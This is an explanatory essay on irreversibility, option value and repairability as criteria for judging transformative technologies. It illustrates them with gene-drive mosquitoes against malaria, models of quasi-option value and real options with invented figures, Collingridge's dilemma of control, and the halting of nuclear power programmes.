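# Irreversibility, option value and repairability as criteria for judging transformative technologies

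## What do irreversibility, option value and repairability mean?

Irreversibility, option value and repairability are criteria for judging technologies whose effects may outlast the decision to use them. Irreversibility is the degree to which a given party cannot undo a change at an acceptable cost and within a useful time. Option value is the expected value of having a choice available later. Repairability is the ability to stop a technology and to undo or compensate for the damage it has done. Much of the vocabulary comes from environmental policy. The governments that adopted the Rio Declaration in 1992 agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against "serious or irreversible damage". Philosophers, economists and strategists have since applied these ideas to genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI).

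African governments now face a decision that shows how the criteria differ. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, 95% of them in Africa, and existing defences are weakening. Okumu (2026), in *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*, describes mosquitoes that survive key insecticides and parasites that respond less well to frontline medicines. One possible remedy is the gene drive, a genetic construct that a mosquito passes on to more than half of its offspring, so it spreads quickly through a population. The construct can make females sterile or stop the malaria parasite from developing inside the mosquito.

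*A male-drive female-sterile system...* (Strampelli, Willis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes self-limiting from self-sustaining systems. A self-limiting system needs large, repeated releases, and the mosquito population recovers once they stop. A self-sustaining drive could in theory spread indefinitely from a release as small as 1% of the local population. Nobody has yet released a self-sustaining drive in the wild, but *Considerations for Postrelease Environmental Safety Monitoring of Gene Drive-Modified Mosquitoes* (Abram, Bouyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that cage tests have succeeded and that planning for field tests has begun.

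Irreversibility concerns whether the mosquito population could return to its earlier state. With the self-limiting kind, the ministry only has to stop the releases, but stopping them changes very little with the self-sustaining kind. This is why the biologist Esvelt (2025), in *Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation*, argues that such a release "isn't a trial – it's deployment".

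Option value concerns the choices the ministry will still have next year. If it starts with self-limiting mosquitoes, it can switch to the self-sustaining kind later, but if it starts with the self-sustaining kind, reversing the decision will not bring back a drive-free population. But keeping the choice open costs money. Lanzaro and Kormos (2025), in *Response to “Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation”*, argue that ridding Africa of malaria through endless releases is far too expensive. They would rather test the self-sustaining kind now, on remote islands whose mosquitoes do not interbreed with mainland ones.

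Repairability concerns what anyone could do if the release went wrong. The review *The Promise and Challenge of Genetic Biocontrol Approaches for Malaria Elimination* (2023) says that heavy use of ordinary insecticide might halt a small, confined release. For larger or less confined releases, the main proposal is a "reversal" drive, a second gene drive that overwrites the first. Esvelt calls it the only robustly demonstrated means of recall, but the demonstration cited was in yeast, and the 2023 review found that no genetic method of halting a drive had yet been adequately tested in vivo. Even a reversal drive that stopped the first drive might not undo its effects. The European Food Safety Authority's *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines* (2020) warns that it may neither restore the wild type nor fully redress the ecological effects of the first drive.

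Damage can also be repaired without being fully reversed. According to *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations*, the 2014 paper that proposed reversal drives, a succession of drives could restore the original gene sequence and leave only the editing machinery in the mosquitoes' DNA. If those remnants did no harm, the damage would be repaired even though the population had not returned exactly to its original state. But if a failed release had led to human deaths, restoring the original mosquitoes would not repair that harm.

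### For whom, at what cost, over what period?

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that "all losses are irreversible, simply because time is linear." Someone who skips work for an afternoon of tennis never gets those working hours back. If a government builds a highway in May, the chance to use the land for something else that May is lost, even if a later government tears the highway up.

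Whether an act counts as irreversible depends on how one describes it. Every act is irreversible under a narrow enough description and hardly any is under a loose one, and neither result helps anyone choose between technologies. "Releasing mosquitoes on the first Monday in March" is irreversible whichever kind the ministry picks. The description that matters to a regulator is "having a gene drive in the population ten years from now", and the two kinds differ under that description. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and call everything reversible, since with unlimited money, skill and time somebody could restore almost anything except the dead.

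Sunstein treats reversibility as a continuum, asking what it would cost to restore the earlier state and how long it would take, and then separates an economic sense of irreversibility from an ethical one. A useful definition also has to specify who would do the restoring. Suppose a plantation company fills in a swamp from which a village draws water in the dry months. The company could dig it out again in a few weeks but has little reason to. The villagers own no excavators and cannot afford to hire any, so they cannot reverse the change themselves. A country without a molecular biology laboratory is in the same position when its neighbour's modified mosquitoes fly across the border.

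Whether a change counts as irreversible also depends on the period considered, since a recovery that comes after everyone affected has died does not help them. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so Sunstein calls climate change potentially irreversible "for all practical purposes", even though the gases will eventually leave the atmosphere.

Economists often give the cost condition a narrower meaning, in which an irreversible investment is a sunk cost, money that the investor cannot get back. Spending on advertising is a sunk cost, unlike money in a bank account. An office computer is partly a sunk cost, because it sells second-hand for much less than it cost. In this sense the cautious choice can be irreversible too. A ministry that chooses self-limiting mosquitoes needs large rearing facilities to keep the releases going, and it will not recover most of what it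 spent on them if it later ends the programme.

Reversibility in this sense comes in degrees, and it can change while people are still deciding. A district health office with enough insecticide may be able to stop a self-sustaining gene drive that has reached one valley, but a year or two later the drive may have spread too far for any government to stop.

### Leaving a state and coming back

*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (Schubert and Garfinkel, 2017) gives a more exact pair of definitions. The paper is about strategy for the effective altruism movement, a community that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. It defines the option value of a possible choice as the expected value of having that choice available. Its example is a tax to maintain Sequoia National Park. Someone who may never go there can still have a selfish reason to support the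 tax. If there is a one in ten chance that she will want to visit, and the visit would be worth $200 to her beyond its cost, then having the park available is worth $20 to her now.

They define the reversibility of a decision to leave state A for state B as the reciprocal of the direct cost of returning to A:

reversibility of (A → B) = 1 / direct cost of (B → A)

The direct cost is the cost of the switch itself. The direct cost of restoring a national park that has been built over would include demolishing the buildings, replanting the trees and bringing back the animals, but not the tax revenue lost from businesses that had to leave. If return is impossible, the direct cost is infinite and reversibility is zero.

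The formula covers only the return to the original state, and Schubert and Garfinkel use a piece of cloth to show why. The owner of a white cloth can dye it black at any time, but getting it white again takes far more work. An example with invented prices shows how this affects option value. Suppose dyeing costs $5, bleaching costs $100, and next month a customer will pay $40 for a cloth in one colour, with black and white equally likely. The owner of a white cloth has a 50% chance of needing to dye it, which would bring in $35 after the cost of dyeing, so the option to dye is worth $17.50. The option to bleach a black cloth is worth nothing, because bleaching costs more than the customer will pay. The white cloth is therefore worth $37.50 in expectation and the black one $20, even though the customer will pay the same price for whichever colour she wants.

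Leaving the cloth undyed has option value only because the owner doesn't know what the customer will order. If the owner knew that the order would be for black, dyeing the cloth today would lose nothing. Schubert and Garfinkel add that reversibility is equally useless to someone who will never learn anything further, since she would have no reason to switch back. The extra value of waiting for expected knowledge is called quasi-option value. An irreversible strategy can still be the right one if it has a high enough "core expected value", which is Schubert and Garfinkel's name for what a strategy is worth if one never leaves it.

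Schubert and Garfinkel observe that, because of this asymmetry, a group that could take a hard-to-reverse step in any year will almost certainly take it if the group lasts long enough and the yearly chance never falls below a fixed floor, however low. At a constant 1% a year, the probability is about 63% after a century and over 99% after five centuries. Without such a floor the conclusion doesn't follow, because a group that grew steadily better at resisting the step might never take it.

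### Permanence and severity

Irreversible changes can be minor or serious, and so can reversible ones. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but as Sunstein remarks, nobody wants special precautions to protect wisdom teeth. A faulty software update that freezes a town's parking meters until the next morning is also minor, and a technician can fix it. The extinction of a species is a large and permanent harm, as is a year of air pollution that kills 200 people. Felling a big forest full of wildlife is also a grave loss, but people have restored lost forests, at considerable expense.

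The two properties are somewhat related. Two hundred deaths are worse than two hundred illnesses, partly because the ill can recover. But a long-lasting harm can still be small, so someone who has shown only that a technology's effects will last still has to make most of the argument. Taken literally, the Rio phrase "serious or irreversible" would cover the tooth. Sunstein argues that irreversibility is a reason for expensive precautions only if the change is for the worse and reaches a certain magnitude.

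### Irreversible change as the mark of a transformative technology

Irreversibility can also describe a change without judging it good or bad. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) tried to clarify what people mean when they call AI "transformative". Earlier writers had compared AI's potential to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or had spoken of "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", without saying what would count as comparable or radical. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone looked at past technologies and proposed that the transformative ones all led to practically irreversible change in the course of human life and progress.

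They adopt a definition of irreversible change with three conditions: its effects last a long time; nobody can undo it, except perhaps at enormous expense; and it creates, damages or eliminates something that has no working substitute. They add "practically" because it is hard to be sure that a change is irreversible in theory. The test is whether any motivated group could reverse the change with the will, knowledge and resources it has. The village's swamp would fail this demanding standard, because the company could dig the swamp out.

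Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe two ways in which a technology's effects can become practically irreversible. People may come to depend on the technology, as they have on electricity. Trying to eliminate electricity today would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life by disrupting healthcare and trade. A technology may also permanently change incentives, as nuclear weapons did for any war between great powers. Transformations then differ in breadth, meaning how many parts of life they reach, and in extremity, meaning how large the change is. Nuclear weapons, which transformed warfare, are the main example of "narrowly transformative" technology. Electricity and the internal combustion engine are "transformative" because they reached most of life. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reserve "radically transformative" for change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions,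 which no single technology seems to have brought about alone.

The proposal has weaknesses. One of its own examples of lock-in, a state in which a technology has become very hard to replace, is the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878 and still standard. By permanence alone, the keyboard would rank with the atomic bomb, so the proposal has to rely heavily on breadth and extremity to distinguish them. Electricity shows a gap between the proposal's definition and Schubert and Garfinkel's. Switching off the power stations would cost rather little in itself, but living without them would be terrible. Schubert and Garfinkel's formula leaves out that second cost, so applied strictly it would make electrification look fairly easy to reverse, which is surely wrong. "Acceptable cost" therefore has to include what people would give up by going back, as well as the cost of the change itself.

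Whether a change counts as irreversible depends on the tools available at the time. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that advanced AI might undo changes that once looked permanent, such as the inequalities that colonialism left between nations, though it might equally entrench them.

Many permanent changes are welcome. Few people would want electrification to be easier to undo, and eradicating malaria would be valuable largely because it would last. Regulators don't treat permanence as disqualifying either. For decades, farmers and conservationists have released predators, parasites and diseases to control pests. Abram and colleagues point out that these organisms spread by themselves and persist indefinitely, and that there is usually no requirement to monitor the environment afterwards. Regulators have tolerated these releases, but that doesn't show they were right to do so.

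In the dispute over mosquitoes, Lanzaro and Kormos count persistence as a merit, because a self-sustaining drive would keep working through the civil unrest and pandemics that interrupt other malaria programmes. Esvelt is also open to permanent change, and hopes that successful local trials will build the evidence and public trust needed for later approval of self-sustaining drives. Both sides want to end malaria permanently, but they disagree about how much anyone should know before taking a step that may be irreversible, and about how many people will die of malaria while that evidence is gathered.

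## How much is it worth to keep an option open?

Economists have a method for weighing the deaths a delay may cause against the permanent damage it may prevent. The method grew out of arguments about parks. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods*, applied the reasoning of the Sequoia example to hospitals as well as parks, since either could be costly or impossible to reopen. A park's owner collects nothing from people who value the park but never visit, so the park may close even though it is worth keeping.

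Later economists tried to explain Weisbrod's value as a risk premium, the extra amount that a cautious person pays for certainty. Fisher and Krutilla (1983) point out in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* that preserving a wild valley brings risks too, such as floods and power failures, so the premium could be negative. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, in the same year, found that waiting has value even for someone who doesn't mind risk, because they may learn something before the next decision.

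Financial economists developed a similar idea separately, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought it to a wide audience in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They compared a firm's chance to invest to a call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price.

### The two-period model

Quasi-option value arises only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and the prospect of learning, according to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis. The cloth example showed why uncertainty and learning matter. Irreversibility matters because a ministry that could withdraw a gene drive at no cost would not need to wait for more information. It could release the drive now and withdraw it if the news was bad.

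Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, puts this into symbols. Let x₁ be the decision in the first period and x₂ the decision in the second, where 1 means adopting the technology and 0 means holding off. Irreversibility means that if x₁ = 1, then x₂ = 1 as well. The letter θ stands for whatever nobody yet knows, u₁ and u₂ are the net benefits in the two periods, and E is the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities. Then:

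V(adopt now) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)]

V(wait, no learning) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)]

V(wait, learning) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)]

Here "max" means choosing the better x₂. The two formulas for waiting differ only in the order of "max" and "E". Without learning, the ministry has to make a single choice for all the possible states of the world, so it takes the averages first and then picks the higher one. With learning, it finds out θ and makes the best choice for that case. The quasi-option value is the difference between them:

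quasi-option value = V(wait, learning) − V(wait, no learning)

Option value is never negative, because a ministry that learns something can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. Learning does not change the value of adopting now, since the news comes too late to change anything.

### A worked example

Suppose a ministry can release a self-sustaining gene drive this year or next. The figures here are invented. A release this year brings an immediate benefit of 5. From next year the drive brings a further 30 if it is harmless (probability 0.7) or a loss of 50 if it is harmful (probability 0.3). Never releasing it is worth 0. There is no discounting, so a benefit next year counts as much as one today.

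| Choice | If harmless (0.7) | If harmful (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 5 + 30 = 35 | 5 − 50 = −45 | 11 |
| Wait, learn nothing, release next year | 30 | −50 | 6 |
| Wait, learn which it is, release only if harmless | 30 | 0 | 21 |

A ministry that expects to learn nothing should release the drive now, because releasing it is worth 11 and waiting is worth only 6. But if it expects to know by next year whether the drive is harmful, waiting is worth 21 and it should wait. The quasi-option value is the difference between the two values of waiting, 21 − 6 = 15.

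Small changes in the numbers can reverse the result again. Suppose a reversal drive costing c could undo all the harm, so that the loss in the harmful case would be c instead of 50. Releasing now would then be worth 26 − 0.3c and waiting would still be worth 21, so releasing now is better if c is below about 16.7. But the repair has to be reliable. If the drive cost only 10 but failed half the time, the average loss in the harmful case would be 35, and the ministry should still wait.

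A large enough immediate benefit also favours releasing now, because waiting permanently forgoes it. In a country with many malaria deaths, that benefit could be much larger than 5. If it exceeds 15, the ministry should not wait.

The third change is to suppose that next year's research has only some chance of settling the question. Waiting is then worth 6 plus 15 times that chance, which is less than 11 if the chance is below one third. The chance would be well below one third during a moratorium in which nobody funds research.

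All three thresholds come from one inequality. As long as the ministry would release the drive next year if it learned nothing, releasing now is better when

immediate benefit > chance of learning × chance of harm × size of harm

With the original numbers, the right-hand side is 1 × 0.3 × 50 = 15. The 30 doesn't appear in the inequality. Raising it to 300 would make the drive far more attractive but give the ministry no reason to hurry, because it would collect the 300 next year anyway. This holds only if the later benefits survive the delay, which they don't always do, because some options expire.

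Real evidence is rarely conclusive. Suppose a year of laboratory work gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the drive is harmless or harmful, and the ministry releases the drive only if the result is reassuring. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 30 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 50 = 13.8, still more than the 11 from releasing now. If the tests were right less than about 72% of the time, releasing now would be better. Below about 58%, the tests would be worth nothing, because the ministry should release the drive even after a warning.

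The ministry should pay at most 10 for the research, because its best choice without any research is to release now, for 11, and with perfect research it can get 21. This limit differs from the quasi-option value, which Fisher and Krutilla explain is the value of information to someone who has already decided to wait. That can exceed the value of the same information to someone who might have acted at once. They also assume that the first decision doesn't affect what people learn, which is false if only adoption can reveal the harm.

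A permanent ban also closes an option. The OECD illustrates this with a forest that a government can preserve or turn into farmland. Preserving the forest is worth 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it does not, while clearing it later is worth 140 in either case. Waiting lets the government choose the better outcome in each case, so it is better than a binding promise to preserve the forest forever. In the gene-drive example, a ban that no later ministry could lift would be worth 0, compared with 21 for waiting.

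### Why an irreversible investment has to clear a higher bar

Business schools usually teach that a firm should invest if the expected returns, discounted to today's money, are at least as large as the cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, shows how this rule can fail. A firm can build a factory for $800 that will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected returns are worth $1,100, so building now yields an expected profit of $300. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the expected profit is $386 in today's money.

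Building now uses up an option worth $386. Pindyck counts this as part of the cost, which brings the full cost to $1,186, more than the $1,100 the factory is worth. The firm should build at once only if construction costs less than about $642, so the returns in this case must be about 1.7 times the cost. Under the ordinary rule, the firm would build at any cost up to $1,100. That rule would be right if the firm had to build today or never.

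McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out the bar for a firm that can invest at any time. Their opening example is a canal through Everglades National Park, where a government can postpone building but cannot undo the ecological damage once it has built. They let the value of a project's future benefits drift up and down at random while its cost stays fixed at F. The best policy is to invest when the benefits first reach

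C* = F × ε / (ε − 1)

where ε is the solution greater than 1 of

½σ²ε(ε − 1) + gε = r

Here σ² measures how much the benefits fluctuate in a year, g is their expected growth rate and r is the discount rate. With σ² = 0.02, no expected growth and a discount rate of 2%, ε is 2, so the firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. If the firm expects the benefits to shrink by 5% a year, the threshold drops to about 1.2 times the cost, because the firm has less to gain by waiting. For risk-neutral investors, more uncertainty raises the threshold. McDonald and Siegel add that waiting would have no value if the firm could always recover its investment.

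These multiples depend on particular assumptions about prices and fluctuations, so they don't justify requiring every irreversible technology to promise benefits of twice its cost. A company's sunk costs also differ from an irreversible loss to society. As Fisher and Krutilla point out, a firm that builds too much capacity may suffer badly, but the mistake usually matters little to the whole economy. If power companies drained the hot water beneath Yellowstone, its geysers would stop for everyone, and no later government could restart them. Protecting the geysers keeps both choices open, because Congress can repeal the law that protects the park.

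The real-options literature measures the value of waiting differently from Arrow and Fisher. It takes the best result available when one can postpone the decision and learn, and subtracts the best result available when one must act now or never. In the gene-drive example this gives 21 − 11 = 10, whereas Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is 15. Fisher (1997) discussed how the two concepts are related in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, and later tried to show that they were equivalent. Traeger shows that they are not, although either leads to the right decision if used properly. The OECD cites Traeger's distinction but defines quasi-option value with a formula that gives 10 here, and then concludes that the two concepts are the same. Comparing published figures therefore requires checking which calculation produced them.

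The two measures also need different decision rules. A positive real-options value means that waiting is better, but the benefits of acting now can outweigh a positive quasi-option value. Acting now is better only if its net value exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and what Traeger calls the "simple option value". In the example, the quasi-option value is 15 and the simple option value is 6, which is what the ministry could expect from releasing the drive next year without learning anything. If the immediate benefit were 11, releasing now would be worth 17, which is more than the quasi-option value but less than the 21 that waiting is worth.

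There is little evidence on how large these values are outside finance. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues (2002). It found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Their answers implied that giving up a year in which to learn more would require compensation of over 75% of the average amount they would pay for the cleanup. That is a large share, but it comes from a small survey about one lake. The two results concern different things, and neither gives a figure that a regulator could apply to a new technology.

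### When better information does not call for more caution

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that people who expect to learn more later should be more cautious now in some decisions but not in others. He counts one source of information as better than another if anyone would do at least as well using it, whatever they were deciding.

When a choice is all-or-nothing, the prospect of better information can raise the value of waiting but doesn't change the value of committing irreversibly, so it is never a reason to commit. Releasing a self-sustaining gene drive is roughly this kind of choice, because even a small release may spread.

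Many decisions are about how much to do, and for those the result isn't guaranteed. Epstein describes a planner who can pave over any fraction of some farmland but can never turn the road back into a farm. The better the information she expects, the less she should pave now, as intuition suggests. Fisher and Krutilla obtain a similar result for land that divides into separate plots, provided developing one plot doesn't affect the benefits of developing another. But Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when partial development is possible.

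Epstein's counterexample is a person who divides her wealth between three periods. Money she spends now is gone, so saving keeps her options open. Before deciding how much to save in the second period, she learns something about the return on those savings. The prospect of learning this gives her a reason to save more in the first period, so that she can profit from the information. But it can also lead her to spend more, because she will manage her later money more efficiently and can worry less about the future.

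Which effect is larger depends on how strongly she dislikes uneven consumption, which Epstein measures with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. If the coefficient is below 1, the prospect of better information makes her save more. If it is above 1, she saves less, and if it is exactly 1, her saving doesn't change.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that she has $100 and values all three periods equally. Her first-period savings keep their value, and her second-period savings will either quadruple or fall to a quarter, with equal probability. If her coefficient is 0.5, she saves $71.90 in the first period when she expects to learn nothing, and $73.80 when she expects to learn the return before choosing her second-period savings. If her coefficient is 2, expecting to learn the return makes her save slightly less, $70.30 instead of $71.10.

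Something similar can happen with pollution. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) considers a product that people consume now and that may prove toxic later, with a risk that depends on the total amount consumed. Society could wait for scientists to learn more about the danger and then adjust its consumption, which the paper calls "learn then act". But the more later consumption responds to what scientists learn, the more risk people carry into the future, which is a reason to cut back beforehand.

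In Gollier and colleagues' model, expected scientific progress justifies earlier cuts only if people's "prudence", their tendency to save more when future income becomes riskier, is more than twice their aversion to risk. If relative risk aversion is constant, its coefficient must again be below 1. They call their conditions "quite restrictive but plausible". Even if the prospect of further research adds nothing to the case for restricting a suspected poison, the expected harm may be reason enough to restrict it today.

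Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that such exceptions are rarer than they look. They accept the savings example but regard it as a special case, because the saver cares so much about keeping her consumption steady. They expect better information to favour flexibility when a decision-maker simply adds up benefits over time, as cost-benefit analysts usually do. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also attributes the effect's failure to a low willingness to shift consumption between periods, and adds that the effect holds whenever information is worth more to people with greater flexibility.

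Narain and colleagues also reinterpret another of Epstein's examples, in which a firm orders machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Better information leads the firm to order fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, and more machines if they cannot. Epstein treats this result as ambiguous. Narain and colleagues answer that the firm is choosing flexibility both times, because a small stock of machines allows the widest range of output in the first case and a large stock does in the second. This is a fair defence of the principle, but it makes the principle less useful, because a regulator still has to find out which choice is the flexible one, and that may not be the one that looks cautious.

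The OECD points out that money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, which is a reason to wait for better science, but that warming may also be irreversible, which is a reason to act now. The option argument has to include both losses, because otherwise an analyst can make it support either policy by choosing which loss to count.

### Counting the same value twice

A person who ignores future learning can undervalue waiting, and one remedy is to add the missing value. Fisher and Krutilla describe this addition as a subsidy for preservation. In the gene-drive example, a ministry that ignored learning would compare 11 for releasing now with 6 for waiting. Adding 15 to the value of waiting would raise it to 21, and the ministry would correctly choose to wait.

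Adding the quasi-option value of 15 can lead to the wrong decision if the ministry has already allowed for learning. Suppose the immediate benefit is 20 instead of 5. Releasing now is then worth 26 and waiting with full learning is worth 21, so the ministry should release now. An analyst who adds 15 to the 21 gets 36 and wrongly advises it to wait. The OECD quotes a textbook by Freeman and colleagues that describes quasi-option value as "a benefit of adopting better decision-making procedures". Someone who has already worked out the best sequence of decisions does not need to calculate it.

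A similar mistake is easy to make with Pindyck's method. He subtracts the value of the lost option from the value of acting now, and recommends acting if the result is positive. With an immediate benefit of 20, the result is 26 − 21 = 5, so the ministry should release the drive. But if it then compares this 5 with the 21 from waiting, it subtracts the value of the lost option twice.

Schubert and Garfinkel avoid the problem by separating core expected value from option value, because core value is calculated as if nobody ever changes course. In the example, waiting has a core value of 0, since the drive is never released, and the option to release it later is worth 21. The problem is harder to notice when the estimate of the harm already includes lost opportunities. If part of the loss of 50 represents medicines that scientists could no longer discover after an ecosystem collapsed, the value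 of those medicines should not be counted again as option value.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

The calculation assumed a 30% chance of harm, but for a new technology there may be no sound basis for such a figure. Sometimes a rough estimate is enough. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, releasing now beats waiting with full learning only if the chance of harm is below 10%. The ordinary comparison, between releasing now and never releasing, would favour release up to almost 44%. Experts whose estimates range from 15% to 40% can therefore still agree that the ministry should wait for the evidence. If their estimates ranged from 1% to 40%, the calculation would not settle whether to wait.

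The OECD notes that waiting may also give people better information about the probabilities themselves. Suppose one group of scientists puts the chance of harm at 2% and another at 58%, and the ministry finds them equally credible. The average is 30%, so releasing now is still worth 11. If a year of research showed which group was right, but not whether this drive was harmful, the ministry could release the drive next year if the lower estimate was right and abandon it if the higher one was. Waiting would then be worth about 14.2, so the better estimate alone would justify the delay.

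In that example, the ministry still has to judge how credible each group is. If it is unwilling to, it could compare regrets, meaning how far each choice might fall short of the best choice in hindsight. Releasing now falls short by 45 if the drive is harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence falls short by 5 if the drive is harmless. A ministry that wants to keep its largest possible regret small should therefore wait. But the same rule would favour waiting even if the chance of harm were one in a million, when waiting would almost certainly lose the benefit of 5 without preventing any harm.

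## When can a technology be stopped and its damage undone?

In the gene-drive calculations, the ministry could learn about the harm before releasing anything. With many technologies, people discover the harm only by using them widely, and by then so much may depend on them that changing them is slow and expensive. The British scholar David Collingridge called this the "dilemma of control" in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*.

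### The dilemma of control

To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains why Collingridge thought people can seldom do both at once. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. By the time these effects were obvious, many other technologies depended on the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

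Collingridge did not think better prediction could solve the problem. He agreed with the philosopher Karl Popper that people can always be wrong, so he advised them to choose decisions they could easily correct. He called a decision "corrigible" if people can discover quickly and cheaply that it was a mistake, if the mistake does little damage, and if they can end that damage quickly and cheaply. He admitted that corrigible decisions usually cost more.

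Electricity supply is a good example. Genus and Stirling note in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that a system of many small units leaves more choices open than one that relies on a few very large ones. A company that finds a fault in its third small generator can change the design of the fourth, while a company that has spent ten years building one enormous plant has to live with the fault or write off the plant. However, the company that builds small generators gives up the savings that come with size.

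Croy objects that nobody can follow this advice when it matters. To pick the most corrigible path, a developer has to know the cost of monitoring for errors, suffering them and correcting them. In 1908 nobody had the foresight or the instruments to monitor air pollution from cars, so nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it. The developer also has to decide how much of a limited budget to spend on corrigibility, but the value of being able to correct a harm can't be predicted if the harm itself can't be.

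Croy also doubts that keeping options open means much by itself. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number left is always practically infinite. The number worth having is what matters, and estimating it takes some ability to predict. Mistakes may also be rare or trivial, and when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible approach may be just as reasonable. He therefore proposes a weaker rule, that at least some of the alternatives under development should be corrigible.

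Croy is right about the price, but developers can see some warning signs early. Genus and Stirling list the features that Collingridge found in large, inflexible technologies: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. An engineer can estimate how long a plant will take to build without knowing what harm it might do. These features show which of two designs would be harder to correct, but not how much extra to pay for the easier one.

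According to Genus and Stirling, researchers who cite the dilemma tend to overlook Collingridge's account of why technologies become entrenched. One cause is what he called the "hedging circle". Planners who fear power shortages assume that demand will grow quickly and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more electricity because more is available, which makes the forecast look right. Competition can also entrench a technology when every firm tries to perfect it and none explores another. Experts who depend on a technology's sponsors may also be slow to criticise it.

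Genus and Stirling would judge innovation by qualities observable now, such as openness, diversity and flexibility, more than by predictions of its results. They also point out that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but never explained how to identify them or how they would get power over the decision. They add that his preference for small steps is poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which may require large, rapid changes.

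Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but often manageable. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new kind of engine still burns fuel, for example, and scientists already know a good deal about the effects of exhaust. Regulators in rich democracies usually acted late on pollution, after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but they did catch up. The article adds that this counts as success only if the delay doesn't lead to sudden collapses or irreversible changes in nature. That exception is large and would probably include a self-sustaining gene drive.

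### Stopping nuclear power

Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, calls a technology reversible if people can both stop its further development and deployment and undo its undesirable outcomes. Together these abilities are very close to repairability. A country can have one without the other. For example, if its government bans a pesticide, the pesticide already in its rivers will still be there.

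Bergen arrived at these conditions by comparing the early decades of nuclear power in India, France and the United States. In his account, a technology consists of ideas and institutions as well as machines. When these fit together, people who act on one tend to strengthen the others, which keeps the technology going. This cycle becomes easier to break when the parts start to conflict and critics have the information, money or legal standing to exploit the conflict.

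India had very little of any of these. In 1954 the physicist Homi Bhabha proposed a three-phase plan meant to lead to reactors running on thorium, which is much more plentiful in India than uranium. The plan suited a newly independent country that wanted to develop by its own efforts. The atomic energy department answered directly to the prime minister, and the same organisations did civil and military research, largely in secret. There were safety problems, but outsiders could learn little about them and had nowhere to take their complaints. The plan was still guiding Indian policy when Bergen wrote, although nuclear power supplied only about 4% of the country's electricity.

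France also had a secretive programme run by a technical elite, but two state bodies disagreed about its purpose. The atomic energy commission, the CEA, favoured French gas-graphite reactors, which were good at making weapons plutonium. The state electricity company, EDF, had no military role and wanted cheap power. EDF's managers argued that France should judge reactors by the cost of a kilowatt-hour, and by the end of the 1960s this argument had won acceptance for the American pressurised water reactor. Bergen calls this a partial reversal. France replaced its reactor type and took power-station construction away from the CEA, but the programme went on to supply over 75% of the country's electricity.

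The cycle broke only in the United States. The government had promised nuclear power that was safe, cheap and in private hands, and by the 1970s it was becoming clear that these promises conflicted. Private companies needed technical information to build reactors, so the programme could not be as secret as India's. Environmental groups used new legislation and the courts to press for tighter safety rules, which made plants more expensive. In 1974 the government dissolved the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry, and gave regulation to a separate body. Applications for new plants had stopped by the end of the decade, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

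The three countries differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which of these causes mattered most. Bergen concedes that his emphasis on symbols and power may have led him to underrate economics, and rising costs could explain much of the American outcome. But the costs were decisive partly because private firms had to bear them, whereas a government that valued independence or plutonium could have kept paying.

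The halt was also incomplete. The United States stopped building reactors, but its existing ones, 104 by Bergen's count, kept running and producing waste that had no permanent disposal site.

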